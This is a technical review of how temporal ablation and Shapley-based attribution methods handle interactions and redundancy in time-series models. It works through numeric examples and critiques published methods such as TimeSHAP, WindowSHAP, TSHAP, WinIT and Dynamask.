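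In an additive model, the joint error can be smaller than the sum of the separate errors, because effects with opposite signs cancel, but it can never be larger. A positive $I$ is therefore always evidence of an interaction, while a negative $I$ may come from cancellation alone.

A model can pass the check without being additive, because different interactions can cancel out. For example, the model $10\max(c_1,c_2) + 10c_3c_4$ uses four windows of one feature and outputs 20 when every value is 1. Ablating the windows separately gives relative errors of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to the 1.0 from ablating the whole feature. The sums match even though the first two windows are redundant with each other and ablating either of the last two removes the entire second term.

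The windows must not overlap, and the joint run must use the same replacement values as the separate runs. With a running mean, a program that fills in days one after another might average values it has already replaced, which would create a discrepancy unrelated to the network. Calculating all replacements from the original series avoids this.

### Why time series are prone to interactions

Neighboring values in a time series are usually similar, which is called autocorrelation. As a result, the training data contains little information about how the network should respond when one value changes and its neighbors don't. Autocorrelation doesn't create interactions by itself, since a linear model stays additive however correlated its inputs are.

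Suppose two windows always had the same value in training. A network could then have learned to output 20 times their average, their maximum or their minimum, since all three give the same predictions on such data. With both values at 1 and a replacement of 0, ablating one window gives an error of 0.5 for the average, 0 for the maximum and 1.0 for the minimum. Ablating both gives 1.0 in every case. The single-window errors depend on how the network handles unequal values, which never occur in the data.

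Repeated events also create redundancy. A ten-second ECG at 72 beats per minute contains 12 heartbeats. If a network classifies a recording by whether it contains at least one abnormal beat, and the recording has three, ablating a window that covers one leaves two that the network can still detect. Each abnormal beat could score zero even though the classification depends entirely on them. A longer window helps only if it covers all three.

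Networks may also respond to changes over time. Suppose a model outputs the rise in heart rate from hour 3 to hour 6, or 0 if the heart rate fell. For the patient in the intensive-care table, the output is $113 - 99 = 14$. With a replacement value of 85:

| Ablated hours | Output | Signed change | Relative output error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 28 | +14 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | −14 | 1 |
| 3 and 6 | 0 | −14 | 1 |

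The signed changes from ablating each hour separately add up to 0, but ablating the hours together produces a change of −14. This is a real interaction, because the model sets negative differences to zero.

Delays can have a similar effect. If a network predicts danger when blood pressure falls within two hours of a drug dose, ablating either the dose or the later fall removes the warning. Adding the two errors therefore counts the same warning twice, and neither error shows that the network was responding to the combination.

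### Interactions between features

The definition of $I$ also applies to regions in different features. Suppose a network uses the higher reading from a patient's two thermometers. If they always agree and the replacement value is lower, ablating the readings from either one alone doesn't change the output. The whole-feature check doesn't help, because ablating all the readings from one thermometer still leaves the other, so the analyst has to ablate both features together.

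Redundancy could also explain the 22% discrepancy in Freeborough's permutation test of the GRU, which Freeborough attributed to the network using some features to adjust others. Five of the six features are prices of the same index on the same day, so when one is scrambled, the other four may keep the forecast close to its original value. The joint result can't distinguish these explanations, since multiplication and redundancy can both produce a positive interaction. SMAPE is also not proportional to the change in output, so it can produce a small discrepancy even in an additive model, which may fully explain the LSTM's 2% discrepancy.

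Freeborough originally planned to divide each feature's permutation error by the sum of all the features' errors, but rejected this because it assumes that errors are additive. The linear regression that replaced it doesn't solve the problem. Each run permuted only one feature, so unless the regression included an intercept, its coefficients are just each feature's average error, and converting them to percentages gives the same result as the original plan.

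The study does not test whether the effects of ablating single days add up to the effect of ablating them all together, although the ablation maps depend on this. An analyst could test it by ablating a whole price series and comparing the change in each forecast with the sum of the signed changes from ablating each of its 92 days separately.

### Direct and mediated effects

Autocorrelation raises another question, which is whether an early value should get credit for influencing the forecast through a later one. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that many methods confuse these mediated effects with direct ones. It uses models with one feature and two time steps, where the second value partly follows from the first:

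$$x_2 = \delta x_1 + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\delta$ is a fixed number and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The model $f_1 = \beta x_2$ ignores $x_1$, while $f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$ uses it directly. By the paper's criterion, $x_1$ should score zero for $f_1$ and above zero for $f_2$.

The paper then considers a score that measures how far knowing only $x_1$ moves the expected output. Suppose $\beta = \delta = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$. If $x_1$ is one unit above its average, $x_2$ is expected to be one unit above its average too, so the expected output of $f_1$ rises by 1. The expected output of $f_2 = x_2 - 2x_1$ falls by 1. Both models therefore get the same score for $x_1$, even though $f_1$ ignores it and $f_2$ uses it. This tie requires $\gamma = -2\beta\delta$, but $x_1$ gets a nonzero score for $f_1$ whenever $\beta$ and $\delta$ are nonzero.

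Temporal ablation avoids this mistake. It replaces $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ unchanged, so the output of $f_1$ stays the same and $x_1$ correctly scores zero.

The paper's second case is harder for ablation. It removes the noise, so that $x_2 = \delta x_1$ exactly, and adds a third model:

$$f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

The part in brackets is always zero in the data, so $f_3$ gives the same predictions as $f_1$. The paper argues that two models with identical behavior on the data should get identical scores, so $x_1$ should score zero for both. With $\beta = \gamma = \delta = 1$, both values at 1 and a replacement of 0, ablation gives these relative output errors:

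| Ablated step | $f_1 = x_2$ | $f_3 = 2x_2 - x_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating one step makes the two values unequal, which creates an out-of-distribution input on which the models differ. Ablating both keeps the values equal, and the models get the same error. All three of the paper's models are linear, so the signed effects of ablating each step add up and the models contain no true interactions. The example still supports ablating correlated steps together, because that can keep the altered input closer to real data.

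Whether the nonzero score for $f_3$ is a mistake depends on how the score is used. The difference between $f_3$ and $f_1$ doesn't matter to someone studying how the model behaves on normal data, but it does matter if a sensor might be faulty, because an error in $x_1$ would change the output of $f_3$ but not the output of $f_1$.

The paper tested 11 methods on the three models. These are some of the scores for $x_1$:

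| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be above 0) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and ShapTime estimate Shapley values, TS-MULE fits a simple model to the outputs for altered series, and Dynamask learns a mask that marks the important cells. Plain temporal ablation was not tested, but the formulas imply that it would pass and fail the same cases as KernelSHAP.

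These results support only part of the argument. The paper's proof is meant to cover KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, yet both correctly give $x_1$ a score of zero for $f_1$. The proof assumes that $x_2$ changes along with $x_1$, which doesn't happen when a method replaces $x_1$ alone. The evidence that methods confuse direct and mediated effects comes mainly from ShapTime. TS-MULE's result is weaker evidence because the paper counts its score of 0.01 for $f_1$ as a failure but accepts the same score from Dynamask as a correct detection for $f_2$.

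According to the paper, FIT, WinIT and Dynamask are the most promising starting points because their replacement values are consistent with the rest of the series. But FIT and WinIT gave $x_1$ a score of zero every time, so these tests can't distinguish them from a method that always returns zero.

The paper's definition of a direct effect also has the redundancy problem. An input has a direct effect only if it still carries information about the output once all the other inputs are known. When $x_2 = \delta x_1$ exactly, knowing either value reveals the other, so neither input has a direct effect. Both would score zero even though they determine the forecast completely.

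The paper's proposed solution is a larger table of scores, with one entry for each combination of input variable, forecast variable and lag. It leaves open how to calculate entries that meet its criteria. Even with a way to do this, each entry would describe a single input value, so the table could not record an interaction between two input values.

### What the finance surveys say

Arsenault, Wang and Patenaude (2024), in *A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Financial Time Series Forecasting*, call the S&P 500 method a "classic" perturbation method and note that such methods are easy to code and work with any model. Their one reservation about ablation is that zero may be a meaningless value in a time series, and they mention the average of recent days as the usual alternative. In their account of the method, they report that the five prices are nearly equally important,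 but they don't discuss interactions or mention the GRU's 22% discrepancy.

Arsenault and colleagues also suggest grouping features into themes that finance specialists understand, such as volatility, and summing the features' scores to get each theme's importance. With ablation scores, this works only if the effects are additive. A theme made of redundant features could get a total of zero even if the forecast depended on it. Ablating the whole theme at once would avoid this problem and take only one run. More generally, they warn that few studies, if any, have rigorously tested whether their explanations are faithful to the model.

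The broader review by Yeo, Van Der Heever and colleagues (2025), *A comprehensive review on financial explainable AI*, doesn't include the S&P 500 study, but it describes a similar weakness in partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one feature varies. Critics object that these plots assume features are independent, evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs and hide differences between individual cases. The review also mentions Quantitative Input Influence, a group of methods that one study of default risk used to calculate interactions between influential features. So the problem was familiar in finance, but neither survey connects it to temporal ablation.

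### The case for single ablations

Single ablations are still a reasonable way to get a first ranking of features. They take one run per window, and anyone can check a result by repeating that run and comparing two outputs. Testing every pair of the 552 cells in one S&P 500 input sequence would take 152,076 runs and would still miss interactions that involve three or more cells.

Longer windows would catch some interactions between neighboring values, but at the cost of showing less clearly which values matter.

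Interactions may also be too small to affect the ranking. In the S&P 500 study, trading volume came last by a wide margin, so a modest interaction would probably not change its rank. The order of the five prices is much less certain, because their scores are close and each price can partly substitute for the others.

A large error is direct evidence that the network responds to that window, at least for the chosen replacement value. An error near zero may mean that the network ignores the window, or that it can get the same information elsewhere. Before discarding features with low errors, an analyst should ablate all of them together. If the output hardly changes across many samples, the network probably doesn't need them. If it changes a lot, at least some of them matter, even though ablating them one at a time didn't show it.

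## Methods that remove several time regions together

The main obstacle to ablating windows together is the number of runs. A sample with 5 features and 20 windows per feature has 100 regions, and the costs are:

| Ablations | Runs per sample |
| --- | --- |
| The original sample and each region alone | 101 |
| Every pair of windows within a feature, for all five features | 950 more |
| Every pair of regions, including pairs across features | 4,950 more |
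| Every subset of a single feature's windows | 1,048,576 |

Running a small network 4,950 times is quick and gives the interaction $I$ for every pair. The analyst can avoid most of these runs by first ablating each whole feature, then testing pairs only within features where the effect differs from the sum of the effects of ablating each time region separately. Testing the pairs takes 190 runs per feature.

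Testing windows in pairs can still miss redundancy among three or more. In the ECG with three abnormal beats, ablating any two leaves the third for the network to detect, so $I$ is 0 for every pair. Finding larger groups by brute force means testing all subsets of windows, and each extra window doubles the number of subsets.

### Shapley values over windows

The Shapley value condenses the results for all subsets into one number per window. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the windows are the players. Write $v(S)$ for the output when the windows in the set $S$ have their original values and all the others have replacement values. Among $W$ windows, the Shapley value of window $k$ is

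$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(W-|S|-1)!}{W!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{k\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all windows. The bracket is the change in output from restoring window $k$ when the windows in $S$ are already back. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those windows come before $k$.

In the models $10 + 10\max(c_1,c_3)$ and $10 + 10c_1c_3$ from the previous section, only the order of $c_1$ and $c_3$ matters. These are their contributions, divided by the original output of 20:

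| Order of restoring | Max: $c_1$ | Max: $c_3$ | Product: $c_1$ | Product: $c_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $c_1$ before $c_3$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $c_3$ before $c_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Single ablation gave each window 0 in the max model, so the Shapley values recover importance that single ablation missed. In both models, the two windows' Shapley values add up to 0.5, the effect of ablating both windows, because Shapley values always add up to the total effect.

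However, they are the same for both models, so they can't tell redundancy from joint need. The sign of the interaction term $I$ can. An analyst who has both Shapley values and single ablations can recover some of this information. If only pairs of windows interact, and all changes keep their signs, then

$$\phi_k = D_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq k} I_{kj},$$

where $D_k$ is the change from ablating window $k$ alone. The Shapley value is 0.25 above the single-ablation result in the max model and 0.25 below it in the product model. This gives the sum of a window's interactions but doesn't identify its partners.

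When time regions do not interact, the extra computation adds no information. Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022) proved this in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* for autoregressive models, which forecast a series as a weighted sum of its past values. The Shapley value of a past value $y$ with weight $\beta$ and replacement $y^*$ is $\beta(y-y^*)$, which equals the signed change in the forecast from ablating that value alone.

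Most inputs have too many windows to calculate Shapley values exactly, so analysts estimate them from a sample. They can restore the windows one at a time in random orders and average the change in output from restoring each window, which takes $W+1$ runs per order. They can also use KernelSHAP, which runs the network on random subsets of windows and fits a weighted linear model to predict the output based on which windows are present. The model's coefficients approach the Shapley values as the number of subsets grows. Villani and colleagues warn that the weights can become too small for a computer to represent when the input is long.

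### Merging old time steps: TimeSHAP

Merging regions reduces the number of subsets. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, treat each time step, with all its features, as one player, and merge the oldest steps into a single player:

1. Split the sequence just before its newest step.
2. Calculate the exact Shapley value of the older part. With only two parts, this takes four runs.
3. If the value's absolute size is below a chosen tolerance, merge the older part and stop. Otherwise, move the split back one step and try again.

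They tested this at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, on a GRU trained to detect stolen bank accounts. The data contained about 20 million events, such as logins, payments and changes to account settings. In 1,000 sequences that the network had flagged, a tolerance of 0.025 cut the median number of players from 138.5 to 14. Their limit of 32,000 subsets allows exact values for up to about 15 players, so the share of sequences with exact values rose from 10% to 58.3%. The estimates also became more stable, although the standard deviation over repeated runs was still 98% of the mean.

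On average, the newest event accounted for 41% of the network's score and earlier events for the rest. In one sequence of 286 events, the newest contributed almost nothing. A change to the account settings four events earlier contributed the most. It was followed by a login and several payments, a common pattern in account theft. The customer's age also had high importance scores, and an audit later found that the network wrongly flagged older customers more often.

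These results are plausible to fraud analysts, but the study had no known correct scores to check them against. It also didn't compare joint removal with ablating one event at a time, so it doesn't show what joint removal added. Like any method that reports only Shapley values, TimeSHAP divides the effects of interactions among the inputs' scores without measuring them separately.

TimeSHAP can also score single cells. It first finds the important time steps and features, then individually scores the cells where they cross and merges the rest. In an example with 60 time steps and 10 features, this reduces 600 cells to 13 groups.

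Merging old events is safe only if they matter little. The tolerance applies to their combined effect, so the method could merge an old event that raises the score with another that lowers it by the same amount, and miss both effects.

### Windows as players: WindowSHAP

Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, in *WindowSHAP*, object that old time steps aren't always unimportant. In anomaly detection, for example, the anomaly can occur anywhere in the sequence. They use windows of each feature as the players instead, and estimate the values with KernelSHAP. There are three versions:

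- The stationary version cuts each feature into windows of equal length.
- The sliding version compares the inside of a moving window with everything outside it, so no window boundary stays in one place.
- The dynamic version starts with the whole series as one window and keeps halving any window whose Shapley value exceeds a threshold.

Each time step receives an equal share of its window's value, as in the study by Papadeas and colleagues.

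Nayebi and colleagues tested WindowSHAP on networks for brain injury and intensive-care data. For series of 120 hourly steps, merging ten neighboring steps cut computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP on single steps. They also report that WindowSHAP gave better explanations than KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP on two tests that alter high-scoring inputs.

WindowSHAP divides the effects of interactions between windows among the windows' scores, but doesn't measure those interactions separately. The dynamic version can also stop splitting windows too early. If one half of a window raises the output and the other half lowers it by the same amount, the window's value is near zero and the algorithm never splits it. The published pseudocode compares the signed value with the threshold, so it would also fail to split a window with a large negative value.

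*ShaTS* (2025) merges further, with an option to treat each sensor's entire series as one player. An industrial system with 44 sensors and actuators then has 44 Shapley values, however long the input sequence is. Computing time hardly changed as the sequence grew, while SHAP on single cells soon took longer than a second per explanation. With this grouping, the scores no longer show when a sensor mattered.

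### Training the network to accept gaps

These methods all need replacement values for the regions they remove. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues avoid replacement values by training a forecaster, SHAPformer, to work with parts of its input missing. SHAPformer is a Transformer, a type of network that relates all time steps to one another directly instead of reading them in order.

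SHAPformer divides the past week of the series it forecasts into seven daily windows and treats each window and each additional variable as one player in the Shapley calculation. For German electricity demand and prices, this gives 13 players, few enough to run the model on all 8,192 subsets. Computing an exact explanation took 0.60 seconds for demand and 0.73 seconds for prices. WindowSHAP with the same grouping took 3.5 and 5.9 seconds on an ordinary Transformer, and sampling orderings of individual values took 484 and 789 seconds.

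On artificial data with known importance scores, SHAPformer's average error was 1.64 percentage points, compared with 5.41 for WindowSHAP. But the two methods explained different networks, so part of the difference may come from what each network learned. On the demand data, SHAPformer's importance scores also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.60 compared with 0.40 for WindowSHAP. SHAPformer requires a special network, so it can't explain one that is already in use.

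### One window against the rest: TSHAP

Le Nguyen and Ifrim, in *TSHAP*, reduce the problem to two players, a window $w$ and everything outside it, $\bar{w}$. The exact Shapley value is then

$$\phi(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x) - f(x_{\bar{w}})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_w) - f(\bar{x})\big],$$

where $x_{\bar{w}}$ is the series with only the window replaced, $x_w$ is the series with everything except the window replaced, and $\bar{x}$ is the series with everything replaced. The first bracket is temporal ablation with its sign. The second is the reverse, restoring one window to an otherwise empty series. TSHAP therefore needs about twice as many runs as single ablation.

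For the max and product models, this gives 0.25 for each active window, the same as the full Shapley value. But with larger groups, TSHAP's values are exact only for the two-player game. In the ECG with three abnormal beats, the full Shapley value gives each beat a third of the total effect, while TSHAP gives each beat half, for a sum of 150%. Each beat gets half because removing it changes nothing and restoring it alone brings back the whole effect.

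TSHAP averages the two brackets, which discards a measure of interaction it has already calculated. The second bracket minus the first equals $I$, the interaction between the window and the rest of the series. This difference is $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ in the max model and $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$ in the product model. An analyst could report both brackets without running the model again.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested TSHAP on artificial series of 200 steps, each with two bursts of waves. A hand-written model counts the waves and checks whether the two frequencies add up to more than 60. The similarity column shows how closely each method's scores match the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match:

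| Method | Windows | Similarity | Seconds for 30 series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSHAP | Overlapping | 0.906 | 5.95 |
| WindowSHAP, sliding | Overlapping | 0.909 | 9.32 |
| WindowSHAP, stationary | Fixed | 0.802 | 533.99 |
| Shapley sampling | Fixed | 0.801 | 7.86 |
| Single ablation | Fixed | 0.810 | 0.39 |

The three methods with fixed windows have nearly the same score, so estimating full Shapley values had little benefit over ablating one window at a time. TSHAP's lead probably comes from its overlapping windows, but the comparison doesn't include an ablation with overlapping windows to test this.

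TSHAP also did well on five real datasets, where the test set to zero the tenth of each series that a method ranked highest and measured the change in the predicted probability. It scored 0.213 on average, compared with 0.123 for single ablation and 0.091 for Shapley sampling. However, Le Nguyen and Ifrim themselves found that zeros aren't neutral. On 42 of 49 datasets, a classifier was more than 95% confident about an all-zero series. The real-data scores may therefore partly reflect how the classifier responds to zeros.

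### Single cells and forecast steps: TempShap

*TempShap*, from October 2026, treats every cell of the input as a player and calculates separate Shapley values for each step of the forecast. The payoff is the negative squared error of the forecast, so the scores measure how much each cell contributes to the forecast's accuracy rather than how much the model relies on it.

TempShap starts with every cell at its training mean, restores the cells in a random order, and then repeats this in the reverse order. If two cells interact, the one restored later gets credit for the whole interaction, so averaging the two orders gives each cell half. If no group larger than a pair interacts, one order and its reverse are enough to give exact Shapley values. TempShap therefore divides interactions among the cells and doesn't report them separately.

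Weather data with 14 measurements per hour over 24 hours has 336 cells. Removing them one after another in one order, and then again in the reverse order, takes 674 model runs, twice as many as ablating each cell alone. The paper's time profiles use 32 such pairs of orders, or 21,568 runs per sample. In an artificial test where one feature mattered around step 9.5 and another around step 17.5, the profiles were centered on 9.7 and 17.0.

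The experiment most relevant to redundancy uses two features that are noisy copies of the same signal. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, removing one cell at a time assigned the pair 50% of its joint value, while TempShap assigned it 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the figures were 84% and 72%, with spreads too wide to distinguish the two methods. TempShap's advantage therefore depends on redundancy between the features.

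The figure can exceed 100% because Shapley values have to add up to the joint value only for the full set of players, not for each group within it. When the researchers used whole features as players and calculated the Shapley values exactly, the same pair received 347% of its joint value. The credit a group receives can therefore depend heavily on how the analyst divides the input.

The researchers also tested the rankings on data for weather, exchange rates and the oil temperature of an electrical transformer. They overwrote the highest-ranked cells first and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. TempShap beat single-cell removal in 26 of 27 runs when the replacements were training means, but in only 11 of 27 when they were estimated from the remaining cells.

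TempShap's largest leads were with DLinear, a linear forecaster. On the weather data, it scored 1.95 with this model, compared with 0.90 for single-cell removal. A linear model's output contains no interactions, but its squared error does, because $(q_1+q_2)^2$ includes the product $2q_1q_2$. The leads must therefore come from how TempShap measures and ranks errors, so they aren't evidence that it captured interactions inside the forecaster.

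### Meaningful intervals: GRAIL

Cardiologists divide a heartbeat into the P wave, the QRS complex (the main spike) and the T wave. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses parts like these as regions, describes each with features such as its level and peak, and adds facts such as the patient's age and sex as further players. A generative model samples a plausible replacement for any absent region.

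GRAIL, also from October 2026, divides credit using Owen values, which are Shapley values calculated only from orders that keep each region's features together. For example, if the QRS complex has a height and a width and the T wave has only a height, GRAIL excludes two of the six possible orders, those that put the T wave between the QRS features. It therefore divides credit first between regions and then within each region. The credits for the QRS features add up to the credit for the whole complex, but GRAIL again divides the effects of interactions among the features without measuring the interactions.

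In an experiment on thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, age had a larger average score (1.66) than any part of the heartbeat (at most 1.54), and it ranked first for 25 of the 40 heartbeats tested. Ablating only the ECG would not have shown the model's reliance on age.

Menadjiev and colleagues compared GRAIL with 12 other methods on six datasets. They removed each region and checked how well a method's ranking matched the changes in output. These are the results for 100 heartbeats:

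| Method | Regions removed by GRAIL's generator | Regions removed by a simpler replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRAIL | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| WindowSHAP, dynamic | 0.646 | 0.517 |
| Dynamask | 0.616 | 0.366 |

GRAIL was the best method on all six datasets with its own generator, but on none with the simpler replacement. The GRAIL paper says it was also best on real data with the simpler replacement, but dynamic WindowSHAP scored higher on all four real datasets.

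A more basic limit of this test is that it removes one region at a time, so it can't reveal any benefit from removing regions jointly. Single ablation with the same generator would match its results almost perfectly by construction, so a high score shows that GRAIL agrees with single ablation. GRAIL is also slow, taking 17.9 seconds per heartbeat, although a second network that learns to imitate its scores is about a thousand times faster.

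### Two nested stretches: WinIT

Shapley methods average over many subsets. WinIT, by Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, compares only two stretches of a feature, one of which contains the other. It is for networks that make a new prediction at every time step. To score the value at time $a$ for the prediction at time $b$, it removes the feature from $a$ to $b$, then from $a+1$ to $b$, and takes the difference:

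$$I(a,b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b \quad (a < b), \qquad I(a,a) = i_a^a.$$

Here $i_a^b$ is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities at time $b$ when a generative model replaces the feature from $a$ to $b$. The final score of the value at time $a$ is the average of $I(a,b)$ over the $N$ predictions starting at time $a$.

Suppose a network raises an alarm two hours after a jump in lactate at hour 4. Removing hours 4 to 6 changes the prediction at hour 6 by 0.40, and removing only hours 5 and 6 changes it by 0.05. The difference, 0.35, is hour 4's score for that prediction. Leung and colleagues also remove the later values because those values may still carry information about the earlier one.

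The earlier model that outputs the highest lactate reading of three hours shows how this compares with other scores. The original output is 3.9 and the replacement is 1.5. For simplicity, all the scores below use changes relative to the original output:

| Hour | Lactate | Single ablation | Shapley value | Nested difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
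| 6 | 3.9 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

Apart from rounding, the last two columns each add up to 0.62, the effect of removing all three hours. But the nested difference gives hour 4 the highest score, even though the output comes from hour 6. It removes values in a fixed order, from newest to oldest, so it gives the most credit to the oldest value when the values are redundant and to the newest when they are needed together.

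Each nested difference equals the effect of ablating the value alone plus its interaction with the later stretch. For hour 5, that is $0 + 0.18$, where 0.18 is the interaction between hours 5 and 6 from the previous section. WinIT outputs only the sum, but subtracting the single-ablation result would isolate the interaction with little extra computation.

The main experiment used artificial series in which the label changes two steps after a spike. WinIT's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.996, compared with 0.005 for feature occlusion with random numbers and 0.002 for FIT. Much of this gap probably arises because WinIT measures later predictions and FIT does not. WinIT did much worse when $N$ was too small to include the delay. Temporal ablation that measures the delayed output could also detect the spike.

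On intensive-care data, the researchers overwrote the 5% of cells that each method ranked highest. The AUC for predicting death fell by 0.098 with WinIT, 0.068 with Dynamask and 0.047 with feature occlusion. They also overwrote all later values of the same feature, which favors methods that pick early cells. WinIT still outperformed the other methods under two more restrained procedures.

### Learning what to keep: Dynamask

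Learned masks turn the problem into a search for the smallest set of cells that preserves the prediction. Dynamask, by Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, gives each cell a number between 0 and 1. A cell at 1 keeps its value, and lower numbers blend it with nearby values of the same feature. The program adjusts the whole mask $M$ at once to minimize

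$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a\mathcal{L}_a(M) + \lambda_c\mathcal{L}_c(M).$$

The first term is the change in the network's output. The second pushes a chosen share $a$ of the cells toward 1 and the rest toward 0, and the third penalizes sudden changes in the mask over time. The $\lambda$s set the terms' relative weights. Repeating the search with different values of $a$ finds the smallest share that keeps the change in output below a limit. Dynamask adjusts the mask using gradients, so it works only with models that provide them.

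The mask accounts for interactions because it alters all the unimportant cells together. In the lactate example, a replacement value of 1.5 would make hour 6 sufficient by itself, so the mask would leave out hours 4 and 5, even though they could partly substitute for hour 6. For the max model, the smallest mask keeps either $c_1$ or $c_3$, while for the product model it must keep both. The mask's size therefore reflects whether cells are redundant or jointly needed, but the mask gives no interaction score and doesn't show which discarded cells were substitutes.

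Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested Dynamask on a model that adds up the squares of selected cells. They measured recall, or how many of the important cells a method finds across all thresholds. When only a few features mattered, Dynamask scored 0.58, while single occlusion and sampled Shapley values both scored 0.14. Those two methods should agree, since the model has no interactions. Dynamask's lead comes at least partly from its nearly binary scores, which keep important cells above most thresholds.

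They then trained a GRU on a version of the hidden-state data used to test FIT, in which one of the three features was important at every time step. Dynamask's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.85. Integrated gradients came second with 0.79, and no other method exceeded 0.70. Dynamask marked 32% of the cells as important, close to the correct share of one third, while integrated gradients marked 87%.

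Leung and colleagues found that this measure can overstate Dynamask's performance, because Dynamask gives many cells exactly the same score and the usual way of drawing a curve between ties can inflate the area. In their own version of the hidden-state test, Dynamask scored 0.278 with the usual curve and 0.038 without it, while the other methods' scores hardly changed.

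## How well ablation scores perform in tests

Researchers can't see directly which inputs a trained network used, so they check importance scores with two kinds of indirect test. They either build artificial data with known informative values and check whether those values score highest, or delete the highest-scoring inputs and measure how much the output changes. Ablation does well in many of these tests, but the tests often contradict each other, and few of them ablate whole windows of a single feature.

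### Data with a known answer

Suppose a researcher creates synthetic intensive-care tables in which the two classes of patient differ only in their lactate readings from hours 4 to 6. Three of the 18 cells are then informative. An importance method ranks lactate at hour 6 first, lactate at hour 5 second, heart rate at hour 6 third and lactate at hour 4 fourth. Two of its top three cells are informative, so its precision is 0.67. Those are two of the three informative cells, so its recall is also 0.67.

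Average precision summarizes the whole ranking by averaging the precision at each informative cell's rank. Here it is $(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92$. In a large table, a random ranking has an average precision about equal to the fraction of cells that are informative.

Most research groups have written their own software for generating such data. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides a shared Python package. It adds a pattern, such as a pulse or a burst of waves, to background noise, records the pattern's location and compares importance scores with it. Relevance mass accuracy, one of its metrics, is the share of the total score that falls inside the pattern. The pointing game, another metric, checks only whether the highest score falls there. A method that gives one informative cell 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 over 15 uninformative cells passes the pointing game but has a mass accuracy of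 only 0.4. The package also handles several features at once, so an analyst could put the same pattern in two of them to test how redundancy affects ablation scores.

The weakness of all such tests is that the network may not use the information where the researcher put it. If lactate at hour 6 is enough to separate the classes, a network may ignore hours 4 and 5, and a perfectly accurate importance score would then have a recall of only one third. Baer warns that the generating process can also introduce accidental differences between the classes, which a network could learn instead of the intended pattern.

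### Deletion tests and their bias toward ablation

A deletion test does not require a known answer. The tester replaces the top-ranked 5% of the inputs, then the top 10% and so on, and runs the same network each time. If the ranking is good, the output should change quickly. A companion test keeps only the top-ranked inputs and replaces the rest, and the output should then change little. Researchers call the first measure comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency.

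Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2021), in *Evaluation of interpretability methods for multivariate time series forecasting*, proposed two deletion metrics for forecasts. In the form that later researchers use, the area over the perturbation curve for regression is

$$\mathrm{AOPCR} = \frac{1}{KH}\sum_{k}\sum_{\tau=1}^{H}\big|f_\tau(x) - f_\tau(x_{\setminus k})\big|,$$

where $f_\tau$ is the forecast $\tau$ steps ahead, $H$ is the number of steps forecast, $x_{\setminus k}$ is the sample without its top $k$ percent of inputs, and $K$ is the number of percentages tried. The second metric, the ablation percentage threshold, is the share of inputs that the tester has to remove before the forecast moves by a chosen percentage. If a forecast of 20 falls to 17 without the top 5% of inputs and to 14 without the top 10%, the AOPCR is 4.5. If the chosen change is 25%, the threshold is 10% of the inputs.

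In the preprint *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020), Ozyegen and colleagues tested ablation under the name "omission", which removes one cell at a time and keeps the sign of the change. They replaced the removed values with means because noise adds peaks and slopes that may affect the forecast. Their "local mean" is a feature's average within one sample, which differs from how Mujkanovic and colleagues use the term.

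For classifiers, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (*Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, 2023) measure the normalized change in score, $(S(x) - S(\bar{x}))/S(x)$, where $S$ is the predicted probability and $\bar{x}$ is the sample after deletion. This is the signed relative output error, so the test is almost the same calculation as temporal ablation.

That gives ablation an advantage. The additive model from the earlier worked example, $f = 7 + a_1 + 6a_3 + 2(b_1 + b_2 + b_3)$, has an output of 20. Ablation ranks $a_3$ first and the three windows of B next. Deleting the top two lowers the output by 8, and no other pair lowers it further. If the test uses the same replacement value and measures the same change in output as ablation, then ablation identifies the best single input to delete for any model, because computing the scores already involves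 deleting each input separately.

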